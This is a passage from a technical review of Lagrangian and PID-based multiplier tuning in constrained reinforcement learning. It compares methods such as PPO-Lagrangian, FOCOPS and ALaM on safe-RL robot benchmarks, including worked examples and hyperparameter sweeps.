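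A small example shows why λ can be hard to set. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies under a cost limit of 25. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, and policy B earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 0. With a fixed λ, the learner compares 10 − 50λ with 4. If λ is below 0.12, it prefers A, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 0.12, it prefers B, which is safe but gives up more reward than necessary.

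The best solution is to run A in half of the episodes and B in the other half, for an average return of 7 at a cost of exactly 25. No fixed λ makes this mixture score higher than every alternative. At λ = 0.12, A and B both score 4, and so does every mixture of them, including one that runs A 90% of the time. Paternain and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the Lagrangian's maximum at λ = 0.12 is 4 + 0.12 × 25 = 7, which equals the mixture's return.

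The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average. But a player who always chooses rock gives the opponent a reason to switch to paper. Likewise, an agent loses nothing by always running A while λ is fixed at 0.12, but its violations would push λ up if λ were adjustable.

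The basic update makes this adjustment. With η = 0.035 and λ starting at 0, the learner picks A, cost exceeds the limit by 25, and λ rises by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875. This is far above 0.12, so the learner switches to B. Cost is now 25 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats. Averaged over training, the learner earns 7 at a cost of 25, but the policy the researcher saves at the end is either A or B.

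A smaller step does not solve this. With η = 0.001, λ moves by 0.025 at a time and ends up alternating between 0.100 and 0.125. λ swings much less, but the cost still jumps between 50 and 0. Choosing the best policy seen during training, which the October 2025 paper raised as an option, would avoid deploying A but would give a return of 4 instead of 7.

### Straight frontiers make cost jump

Real tasks have many policies between the extremes, so the switch is usually less abrupt. For a given λ, the best policy lies where the slope of the frontier equals λ. If the slope near the limit falls by b for every extra unit of cost, changing λ by δ moves the best policy's cost by δ/b. The straighter the frontier, the smaller b is, so on a nearly straight frontier even a tiny change in λ can move the cost a long way. The two-policy example is the extreme case, in which the frontier between A and B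 is a straight line with a slope of 0.12.

The same quantity determines whether the basic update converges. If the learner adapted fully to each new λ, every update would multiply the distance between λ and its correct value by 1 − η/b. The distance shrinks only if η is less than 2b. With η = 0.035, λ would converge only if the slope fell by more than 0.0175 per unit of cost. The same η can therefore work on one task but make λ oscillate indefinitely on another with the same limit and a straighter frontier. This calculation is simplified because a real network adapts slowly, and the delay can also cause oscillations.

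This sensitivity may also help explain why the fixed multipliers often missed the cost limit. At a limit of 25, their mean costs on the four velocity tasks ranged from 0.5 to 6.3. On Button, where the frontier is nearly straight, the fixed λ also produced a cost far from the limit. Spoor and colleagues attribute the Button result to smoothing of the estimated curve. The two explanations are compatible, because a small smoothing error in λ matters most where cost responds strongly to λ.

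### Letting the multiplier run after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why this failure is probably common. Although an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that never acts at random, constraints often force the optimal policy to randomize. Whenever they do, at least one other policy must score equally well at the right λ, and a learner may find that one instead.

They proved that the agent can still meet every requirement in the long run, with probability one, if λ keeps changing while it acts and it always uses the best policy for the current λ. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the gap between any single reward and its required average. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so the policy in use when a researcher stops the process may not be good.

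Ordinary training that updates the policy and λ together also delays the policy's switch. In one run, after about 382,000 rollouts (short stretches of experience), λ passed the point where the policy should switch, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. Meanwhile λ kept growing, which made the temporary violation larger.

Their remedy, state augmentation, removes this delay by training one network on many randomly chosen values of λ. After training, the agent updates λ from its own recent behavior, so λ records how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. They tested this in a simple two-dimensional world where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs met all four requirements.

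In the two-policy example, such an agent would alternate between A and B and meet the limit on average. But every episode of A would still have a cost of 50, so the method doesn't help a designer who needs each episode to be safe. The agent also has to keep measuring cost after deployment, which may be impossible for a physical robot if only the simulator could detect the unsafe events.

A newer version by Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, gives the agent a running total of its past violations instead of λ. The penalty for further violations rises with this total, up to a maximum rate. They proved that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so their per-step averages shrink toward zero. The proof applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions, so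 it doesn't cover the Point robot, whose sensor readings and motor commands are continuous.

### Guarantees for the policy that someone deploys

Averaging is another way to recover the right mixture. Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to a policy that picks at random from all the policies produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this requires storing all of those policies, and that any one of them may badly violate the constraint. Practitioners therefore deploy the final policy, which the proofs do not cover and which is typically sensitive to hyperparameters. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) also argues for guarantees about the final policy.

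One solution is to change the objective so that the mixture becomes the only best answer. Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the two-policy example at λ = 0.12, this penalty lowers the score of any mixture that uses A more than half the time, which removes the incentive to drift toward A. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, their method performed about as well as established baselines, so the stronger theory has not yet produced a clear practical advantage.

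*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds a bonus for randomness, or entropy. If the bonus has weight 1 in the two-policy example, the best probability of choosing A is 73% at λ = 0.10, 50% at λ = 0.12 and 27% at λ = 0.14. Cost now changes smoothly with λ, so the method can settle on the even mixture if η is small enough. The paper tested a very similar two-action problem in which the best policy chooses one action 30% of the time and the other 70%. A standard method kept oscillating, while the new one converged. The new method also used a multiplier step about one-sixth as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

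Some designers may not want a random policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomization is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect accountability and an explanation for each decision. However, ruling it out can lower the return considerably. In the two-policy example, it leaves only B, with a return of 4.

### Testing at several cost limits

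Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every Lagrangian method at several limits, including at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. They suggest these values:

| Task | Suggested cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

None of the tasks uses the usual limit of 25. A single limit is a poor fit for all of them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, returns on Push and Button collapsed under a uniform limit.

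Other studies have found that methods respond differently to a change of limit. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano-playing robot hands, limited the power used by the hands' motors and tested two safe methods, CPO and CUP, at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played more accurately at the two looser limits, while CUP had its lowest average accuracy at the loosest. Both exceeded the strictest limit at the end of training. The exact ordering of the results is uncertain because each limit was tested with three seeds, but a test at 144 alone would not have shown the violations at 4.32.

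Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should tighten the cost limit during training to add a safety margin. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It trained a Lagrangian baseline on a simulated racing task at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tighter limits did not make the agent safe and instead increased the violation. Part of the increase is expected, since lowering the limit by 10 adds 10 to the violation if the agent's cost stays the same. The study also used only one seed.

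Researchers who test at several limits should also state whether they kept the other settings the same. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) took the hyperparameters of an agent trained at one limit and reused them at other limits in the same environment. Its own method, e-COP, adapted well, but according to the paper, the baselines may need more tuning. If researchers retune at every limit, a user who later changes the limit without retuning may get much worse results.

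*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) draws a different lesson from a similar sweep and recommends choosing the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of its interactions with the patient. Between limits of 2.8 and 3.3, the safety rate of one version of CPO was nearly perfect at some settings and dropped at others. Choosing the limit this way may help when it is only a training device, but not when it is a medical requirement.

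## Multipliers that adjust themselves

An update rule spares the researcher from choosing λ, but someone still has to choose the rule's constants, including how quickly λ reacts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the agent break the limit, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the agent overly cautious. Automatic adjustment therefore saves work only if its constants are easier to choose than λ, or if the same constants work on many tasks.

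### PID control of the multiplier

PID control is a standard engineering technique for holding a measured quantity at a target. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied it to λ. After each round of training, their rule computes

I ← max(0, I + J_C − d)

λ ← max(0, K_I·I + K_P·(J_C − d) + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

The three constants K_I, K_P and K_D are called gains. The integral term, K_I·I, depends on the running total of past violations. If the other two gains are zero, the rule reduces to the basic update, with K_I in place of η. The proportional term depends on the size of the current violation, and the derivative term depends on how much cost has grown since the last measurement. The derivative term is zero when cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement.

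The integral term alone tends to make cost and λ oscillate, because λ keeps rising until cost is back at the limit. It therefore peaks just when a large penalty is no longer needed. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or slow recovery from an overshoot, in most Safety Gym environments.

Suppose the limit is 25, the running total is 100, and cost has just risen from 45 to 60. With gains of K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.02, the total becomes 135 and λ is 1.35 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 2.35. If cost then drops to 20, the total falls only to 130, but the proportional term becomes slightly negative and the derivative term drops to zero, so λ is 1.30 − 0.10 = 1.20. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.35 to 1.30, leaving the penalty almost unchanged after the violation ended.

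A simplified model shows why this helps. Write x for the numbers inside the policy network, g for the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and ∇g for the direction in which g rises fastest. If training moves x smoothly, and the limit must hold exactly, x obeys the equation of a weight on a spring:

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The dots mark rates of change, α is the integral gain, β is the proportional gain, and A depends on the curvature of the reward and cost. The last term pulls x back towards the limit like a spring, and the middle term acts as friction. The proportional gain adds β∇g∇gᵀ, which is never negative, to the friction. Stooke and colleagues found no such general benefit for the derivative term, which acts predictively but can cause instability.

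### Robustness on four Safety Gym tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2, with cost limits of 25, 50, 200 and 50 respectively. They varied K_I over a wide range at proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged each point over four runs. To measure safety throughout training, they added up the violations over the whole run.

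In all four environments, adding the proportional term reduced this total for every K_I below about 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to 0.1, so the usable range spanned about three orders of magnitude. Raising K_I alone could also stop the oscillations, but on DoggoButton1, a K_I of 0.1 without the proportional term made λ swing between extremes, and the agent ended with lower returns.

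This is good evidence that the proportional term makes K_I easier to choose, but weaker evidence about the other constants, because the sweeps used only two nonzero values of K_P and Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand. Their implementation also smooths the cost measurements, with a factor of 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term, and computes growth in cost over a delay of 15 rounds of training. The full method therefore adds two gains, two smoothing factors and a delay to the basic update.

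### Why gains do not carry over between codebases

Stooke and colleagues point out that if a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the starting value of λ and all three gains must also grow tenfold to give the same training behaviour. To avoid this, they rescale the cost part of the policy's update by the ratio of two gradient lengths:

scaling factor = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

With this factor, reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1, whatever the reward's units. When rewards on PointGoal1 were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three training curves differed greatly without the factor but were nearly identical with it.

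Rescaling cannot make one λ right for every task. Spoor and colleagues used a similar rescaling factor in their sweep, and the best λ still varied from task to task.

It also doesn't solve the problem of cost units, because the controller still receives the violation in whatever units the code uses. If the Point robot has an average cost of 60 against a limit of 25, the violation is 35 per episode but 0.035 per step. A codebase that measures cost per step needs gains 1,000 times larger to produce the same λ. The implementation by Stooke and colleagues also multiplies costs by one tenth, so anyone who copies their gains without this factor gets a different controller.

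The formula also varies between papers. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on problems with several constraints, uses a PID rule that adds the three terms to the previous λ instead of computing λ afresh from them. Adding K_P times the violation in every round is the same as the basic update, so K_P in this version has the effect of K_I in the original, and K_D has the effect of the original K_P. A researcher who copied the gains by name from one paper to the other would be setting different terms. *LOCU* calls the choice of the three gains "a practical bottleneck".

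### Tying the policy's learning rate to λ

PID control leaves the policy's own learning rate fixed, although the best rate changes with λ. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 10. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when λ was fixed at 1, but worse when λ was fixed at 5. A large λ magnifies the cost term and makes the objective steeper, so a learning rate that worked with a smaller λ can overshoot. Stooke and colleagues address the same problem by dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ.

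Chen and colleagues derive two formulas for the policy's learning rate:

rate = H₁ / (λ + H₂)  or  rate = H₁′ / (λ + H₂′)²

Chen and colleagues set H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3 in the first formula, which gives a learning rate of 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5. The second formula uses H₁′ = 0.015 and H₂′ = 6. The derivation assumes that the objective has a single, well-rounded optimum, which they acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning. Each formula replaces one learning rate with two constants, and λ still follows a PID rule with three gains, so the method has five settings.

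The test used the same constants on four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another simulated benchmark, in which a ball or a car either runs along a track or drives in a circle. On the two circle tasks, both formulas beat every fixed learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and on the two running tasks they roughly matched the best fixed rate. This is direct evidence for method transfer, although the four tasks are closely related and the PID gains were the code library's defaults.

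The robustness test, on the car-running task alone, is less convincing about safety. Chen and colleagues multiplied the fixed learning rate, H₁ and H₁′ by eight factors from 0.2 to 4:

| Learning rate | Mean return over the eight factors | Spread of returns (standard deviation) | Factors with mean cost within the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 514 | 41 | 5 of 8 |
| First formula | 529 | 16 | 4 of 8 |
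| Second formula | 531 | 15 | 5 of 8 |

The formulas made return much less sensitive to the setting, but they did not make the agent more likely to meet the limit. Much of the difference in return comes from the smallest factor, where the fixed rate was 0.00005 and the agent apparently learned too slowly.

### Learning the safety threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024) extends SAC and automates different settings. It learns the safety threshold ε, which limits the estimated probability of future failure, and the entropy temperature, which determines how much randomness the policy keeps for exploration. Researchers usually fix both values.

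The method learns ε and the temperature by meta-gradients. It first updates λ and the policy in the usual way. Then, on a fresh sample of recorded experience, it calculates how the updated policy's results would have differed if ε had been slightly higher or lower, and adjusts ε accordingly. It does the same for the temperature. Both start at 1 on every task, but each needs its own learning rate. Honari and colleagues cite earlier work by Calian and colleagues that used meta-gradients to learn the multiplier's learning rate.

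The starting value of λ remains a manual choice. Honari and colleagues tuned it for an ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC and reused those values in their own method. The table compares the two methods during training on five simulated tasks, where any violation ends the episode:

| Task | Starting λ | Ordinary method: return; violation rate | Meta SAC-Lag: return; violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
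| Humanoid under a speed limit | 10 | 956; 0.42 | 813; 0.49 |
| Robot closing a drawer | 10 | 2.2; 0.69 | 63.1; 0.20 |
| Car driving in a circle | 100 | 11.7; 0.10 | 13.8; 0.31 |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | 1,000 | −6.6; 0.66 | 7.5; 0.004 |
| Hand rotating an egg | 100 | 128.7; 0.21 | 115.4; 0.11 |

Meta SAC-Lag had fewer violations on three tasks and more on the other two. The starting λ varies by a factor of 100 across these five tasks, so a user would still have to find a value for a new task.

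When an algorithm adjusts the threshold ε to improve its own objective, the final value is only a training device and no longer the designer's safety requirement. A designer who needs a particular failure rate has to check the trained agent against that rate separately.

Honari and colleagues also trained the method directly on a physical robot arm, a Kinova Gen3, which had to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup. Collisions and spills counted as violations. The resulting policy performed comparably to policies trained in simulation and then run on the arm, even though sensor noise and other physical limits slightly hindered it. Treating spills as violations also made the arm move more smoothly, without any explicit reward for doing so. However, policies trained with a more detailed reward could pour successfully more often.

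### A separate multiplier for every state

All the methods so far use one λ for the whole task, so the penalty per unit of cost is the same in every state. Some researchers instead require safety in every state, which means each state needs its own multiplier. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many possible states, so a neural network has to compute the multiplier from the state. The multipliers these networks produce oscillate even more than a single λ. Raising the multiplier inside a hazard also tends to raise it in nearby safe states, and later updates can undo an increase that is still needed.

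Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise PID control for adding hyperparameters, for lacking theoretical guarantees and for often failing to beat the basic update. Their own method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. It also trains the multiplier network towards an explicit target for each state s:

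target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Here F(s) is the agent's expected cost from s onwards, and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. Whenever violations remain too large, ρ grows by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy, that expected cost is a convex one, and that the networks can represent every function exactly.

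The method replaces η with six constants: the growth rate and maximum of ρ, the learning rate for the multiplier network (0.00001), the interval between its updates (200 policy steps), the number of training steps per update (5), and the number of sampled actions used to estimate F (5). The experiments also relax the requirement of zero expected cost to a tolerance of 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, and report one list of settings for all of them. The tasks include reaching goals, pressing buttons, driving in circles and running under a speed limit, with robots ranging from Point to Ant. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over the eight tasks, among the methods tested, which included versions of SAC with a single λ and with PID control. It is encouraging that one list of settings worked on such different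 robots. But the paper's ablation compares two ways of training the multiplier network, not different values of the new constants, so a user cannot tell how precisely those values have to be chosen.

### Claims of low sensitivity

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, make one of the clearest claims that a constrained method needs little tuning. Their method, FOCOPS, first finds the best allowed change to the policy, ignoring the form of the network, and then fits the network to the result. They tested it on six simulated robots with speed limits. Return was 7.4% lower on average when the parameter λ was set to values other than the best one, 1.5.

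This λ is a temperature that controls how greedily the new policy favours the actions that look best. The Lagrange multiplier for cost is a separate variable, ν, which FOCOPS adjusts with a basic update at a fixed learning rate of 0.01. The sensitivity tests never changed that rate, so the 7.4% does not measure how sensitive FOCOPS is to it.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. At a temperature of 0.1, return was about 27% lower than at 1.5 on average over the six tasks, but roughly 50% lower on Walker2d. When Zhang, Vuong and Ross moved to two circle tasks, they lowered the temperature to 1.0 and doubled the limit on how far one update may move the policy.

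They also varied the maximum allowed value of ν, for FOCOPS and for Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO). The table gives average return and cost as shares of what an unconstrained agent achieved, with a cost limit of 0.50:

| Maximum ν | FOCOPS: return; cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return; cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return; cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74; 0.55 | 0.66; 0.51 | 0.61; 0.55 |
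| 2 | 0.73; 0.51 | 0.61; 0.50 | 0.49; 0.52 |
| No maximum | 0.72; 0.50 | 0.55; 0.49 | 0.48; 0.55 |

The paper concludes that none of the three is especially sensitive to this setting. This is fair for FOCOPS's return, but PPO-Lagrangian lost about a sixth of its return when the maximum was removed. A low maximum can also be unsafe. With a maximum of 1, FOCOPS had a cost of 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer, because ν could not rise far enough to enforce the limit.

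Researchers found more sensitivity when they varied the multiplier's learning rate. *CSPO* (2026) varied the starting value and learning rate of the multiplier, λ, on navigation and locomotion tasks. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high starting value often produced overly cautious policies, while a low one could cause long periods of violation or oscillating cost. The learning rate also strongly affected stability. CSPO's own method is less dependent on λ because it adds a separate correction that moves the policy back towards the limit. The paper describes the result as "improved robustness rather than complete insensitivity", and the correction has its own coefficient.

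Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use a fixed penalty weight instead of an adaptive multiplier. They argue that when the aim is zero cost, the right multiplier may grow without bound in very dangerous states and cause numerical problems. Their method trains with a penalty weight of 5, then corrects unsafe actions in up to 20 small steps before the agent carries them out. They kept this weight and a cost threshold of 0.1 across six tasks in their toolkit SafeRL-Kit, from balancing a pole to driving a car. In theory, a fixed penalty gives the same solution as the right multipliers if it is at least as large as the largest of them. Because nobody knows that maximum in advance, the method also needs to correct actions.

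### Tuning can itself be unsafe

A bad setting wastes computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot, each setting tried means training another agent that may violate the limit. If a researcher tries ten settings on the Point robot for a million steps each, and cost averages 50 per episode, the robot spends 500,000 steps inside hazards before anyone has chosen a setting. Honari and colleagues similarly argue that the tuning required by conventional safe methods hinders their use on real machines, because repeated unsafe actions could catastrophically damage the system.

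Published safety results normally leave out these trial runs. Stooke and colleagues total the violations throughout training, but only for one run at a time. A total for the whole search would show the advantage of a method that works on the first attempt over one that needs fifty trials to reach the same final cost.

One option is to tune in simulation, where violations do no harm. Honari and colleagues built a digital copy of their robot arm, and policies trained there also worked on the real one. But this approach works only if settings that are good in the simulator are also good on the machine. Differences in noise, delay or the frequency of unsafe events can change the multiplier's behaviour, and even a change in how the code counts cost can make the gains wrong.

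Another option is to tune offline, on recorded behaviour, which lets the researcher train policies with hundreds of settings without moving the robot. To choose among these policies, the researcher must either estimate each one's cost from the recordings or run it. The estimates are least reliable for policies that behave differently from the recorded ones. Good settings from other tasks can narrow the search, but in the study by Omi and colleagues they gave only about half the benefit of full tuning. That study also measured reward without a cost limit.

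The remaining option is to adjust the multiplier during a single run, as all the self-adjusting methods do. This avoids training agents that are then discarded. The integral and proportional terms respond only to violations that have already happened, but the derivative term can act earlier. When Stooke and colleagues raised the limit on PointGoal1 from 10 to 35 during training, derivative control made cost rise more gradually and reduced the overshoot, which would give an operator watching a real machine more time to intervene.

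*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* lets the multiplier change while the agent is in use, but only up to a bound set beforehand. To set the bound, the researchers ran trained models at eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest value up to which return stayed above 75% of its level at λ = 0. The multiplier's step size equals this bound, so one sweep sets both constants. The sweep uses only training tasks, so it causes no violations on the task where the agent will work. But the right bound differs between environments, so using the method in a new kind of environment first requires suitable training tasks there.

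## Seven methods on tasks of rising difficulty

Because simulators are slow, most comparisons of safe methods have covered only a few hyperparameter settings and one level of difficulty. *CRAX*, a benchmark that Tristan Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology published in June 2026, runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. This speed let the team train seven safe methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, mostly with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run, and also test a range of hyperparameter settings.

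The Point robot reaches goals (Point Goal), pushes a block into a goal (Point Push) or drives in a circle (Point Circle). A simulated humanoid runs under a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity) or crouches under a ceiling (Humanoid Height). A six-legged robot walks while keeping some legs off the ground (Spider Lift), a two-legged one avoids stepping on hazards (Walker Pathway), and a two-joint arm reaches for a target without touching hazards (Reacher Reach). The cost limit is 25 per episode on every task, but episodes last from 200 steps on Reacher Reach to 2,000 on Point Push, so the limit allows ten times as much cost per step on Reacher Reach as on Point Push.

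All seven methods are based on PPO or closely related to it:

| Method | How it handles cost |
|---|---|
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts λ with the basic update |
| PPOPID | Adjusts λ with PID control |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of its cost budget is left, and penalizes it once the budget runs out |
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight while cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise |
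| FOCOPS | Finds the best allowed change to the policy, then fits the network to it |
| CRPO | Improves reward when cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not |

Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, serves as a reference.

Many of the tasks are harder than their Safety-Gymnasium originals, so the scores are not comparable. Ant Velocity is an exception, and Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on it in both simulators. Reward approached 3,000 and cost hovered around 25 in both, but learning leveled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

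### Cost stayed near the limit while reward varied

The shared settings came from Brax, whose defaults suit unconstrained walking and running. To check them, Tomilin and colleagues ran two sweeps at Level 1 of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, changing one setting at a time and using three seeds. The first sweep varied the shared settings of PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, with 300 million training steps. The second varied the safety settings of these four and PPOSauté, with 500 million.

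For PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS, cost ended close to 25 with most settings. For example, changing PPOPID's integral gain by a factor of 100 left cost between 24.2 and 25.2 on all three tasks. Exceptions include PPOLag without an entropy bonus, which had a cost of 32.0 on Reacher Reach, and PPOPID with a low proportional gain, which had a cost of 28.3 on Point Goal.

P3O was less reliable. On Reacher Reach, its cost was 32.2 at the default settings and 49.8 with a lower learning rate. PPOSauté's results depended heavily on its budget discount, which determines how much later costs count against the budget. At 0.95, its costs exceeded the limit, ranging from 84 to 102. At 0.999, its costs were between 0.2 and 11.4, but its reward was slightly below zero on Point Goal and Point Push. This is probably because a cost 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of an immediate one at 0.95, but about 90%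 at 0.999.

Reward varied far more, mostly with the shared settings. PPO's clip range had the largest effect on Point Push. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised reward from 25.3 to 81.2 for PPOLag, from 31.4 to 81.4 for PPOPID and from 34.0 to 82.1 for P3O, with cost still near 25. Raising the entropy bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 brought reward to between 70 and 75 for all three. Checking only whether cost stayed near the limit would not have shown that the default clip range gave less than half the reward of the lower one.

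Three seeds are enough to establish an effect of this size but not a small one. Tomilin and colleagues found that the confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, so they chose ten seeds for the main comparison. Some patterns in the sweeps are therefore probably due to chance. On Point Push, for example, PPOPID earned rewards of 38.2, 20.8 and 36.3 at integral gains of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and there is no obvious reason for the middle gain to be the worst.

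### A fixed multiplier and an adjustable one

The CRAX sweep varied how fast λ adapts, whereas Spoor and colleagues fixed λ itself, which is why these results seem to contradict theirs, in which the best λ at a limit of 25 was almost six times as large on one task as on another. A fixed λ that is wrong for a task stays wrong for the whole run, but an adaptive λ keeps changing until cost reaches the limit, so its learning rate mainly affects how long that takes and how much λ swings on the way. The CRAX runs also lasted 500 million steps, about 14 times as many as those by Spoor and colleagues, so even a slowly adapting λ has enough time to bring cost to the limit.

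CRAX also includes a method with a fixed weight, PPOCost, which subtracts one unit of reward per unit of cost on every task. Its results were much as we would expect from the earlier sweep. At Level 1, its cost was 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity, far below the limit, and 150.8 on Point Push, six times the limit.

Other researchers have found the multiplier's learning rate more important. Ji and colleagues warn against setting it too high or too low. In their 2022 evaluation of safety-critical tasks, Zhang and colleagues reported that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to this rate, because swings in λ noticeably changed the learning curves. The effect was strongest in a method with a separate multiplier for each state. Zhang and colleagues looked at the whole course of training, while the CRAX sweep tables list only the resulting reward and cost. A learning rate can make an agent unsafe for long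 stretches of training and still leave its final cost close to 25.

The CRAX sweep of this rate was also narrow, covering only the default of 3 and two higher values, 10 and 30. CRAX measures violations per step, so the same rate has different effects in episodes of different lengths. At a rate of 30, one extra unit of cost per episode raises λ by 0.15 on Reacher Reach, 0.03 on Point Goal and 0.015 on Point Push. Of these three tasks, only Reacher Reach clearly exceeded the cost limit at this rate, with a cost of 28.3. With three seeds, that may be chance, but it fits the warning that multiplier settings depend on the units of cost.

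### One better default for three tasks

The improvement from a smaller clip range could mean that PPOLag needs separate tuning for each task, or simply that 0.3 is a poor default. Comparing one fixed setting with the best setting on each task separates the two, which is also the idea behind the sensitivity formula of Adkins and colleagues. These are PPOLag's rewards in the sweep of shared settings:

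| Setting | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach | Average share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 33.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 52% |
| Entropy bonus 0.02 on all tasks | 36.4 | 70.1 | 117.3 | 95% |
| Clip range 0.1 on all tasks | 37.2 | 81.2 | 108.7 | 98% |
| Best setting for each task | 37.2 | 81.2 | 117.3 | 100% |

Cost was at most 25.0 in every row except the default on Reacher Reach, where it was 25.6. The default loses 48 percentage points compared with tuning for each task, and using one new clip range for all three tasks recovers 46 of those points. This suggests that PPOLag's default was bad and that it needed little tuning for individual tasks. The same change brings PPOPID to about 95% of its best and gives P3O its highest reward on all three tasks, although P3O's cost was slightly over the limit on two of them (25.3 and 25.9).

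The calculation uses the same three tasks to choose the clip range and to score it, so the choice is untested on any other task. All three tasks are at Level 1, and none involves a walking robot. The sweep changed one setting at a time, so it cannot show whether a clip range of 0.1 and an entropy bonus of 0.02 would work even better together or interfere with each other. The sweep also included no clip range below 0.1, so the best value may be lower.

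FOCOPS has no clip range, but its entropy bonus is a clearer case of a setting that needs tuning for each task. In the shared sweep, FOCOPS did best with no entropy bonus on both Point Goal and Point Push, where it earned 53.5. On Reacher Reach, removing the bonus cut its reward from 112.9 to 22.8. A researcher who tuned FOCOPS on the two Point tasks and kept that setting for Reacher Reach would have lost about four fifths of the reward.

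The clip range also affects which method appears best. At the default settings, FOCOPS led the Point Push sweep with a reward of 50.3, against 25.3 to 34.0 for the PPO-based methods. With a clip range of 0.1, the PPO-based methods reached 81 to 82. Lowering the temperature of FOCOPS from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its reward only to 71.2, even with 200 million more training steps. The ranking at the default settings therefore reflects how well those defaults suited each method. Giving every method the same settings would not have been fairer, because an entropy bonus of 0.02 more than doubled the reward of the PPO-based methods on Point Push but cut that of FOCOPS from 50.3 to 29.3.

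Tomilin and colleagues call FOCOPS the least sensitive method, but their sweep covered only three tasks, all ones where FOCOPS does well at its default settings. On the walking robots it barely moved. At Level 1 it earned 0.4 on Spider Lift, where PPOLag earned 15.5, and 877 on Walker Pathway, where PPOLag earned 8,974. Nobody swept its settings on those tasks, so it is unknown whether better settings would help.

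### Harder levels with the same settings

The tasks get harder in different ways. In Point Goal, the goals shrink and the hazards grow in number and variety. In Point Push, the goal is stationary at Level 1 and moves away at increasing speed at Levels 2 and 3. The humanoid's speed limit drops to 75% and then 50% of its original value. The spider must keep two, then three, then four of its six legs off the ground.

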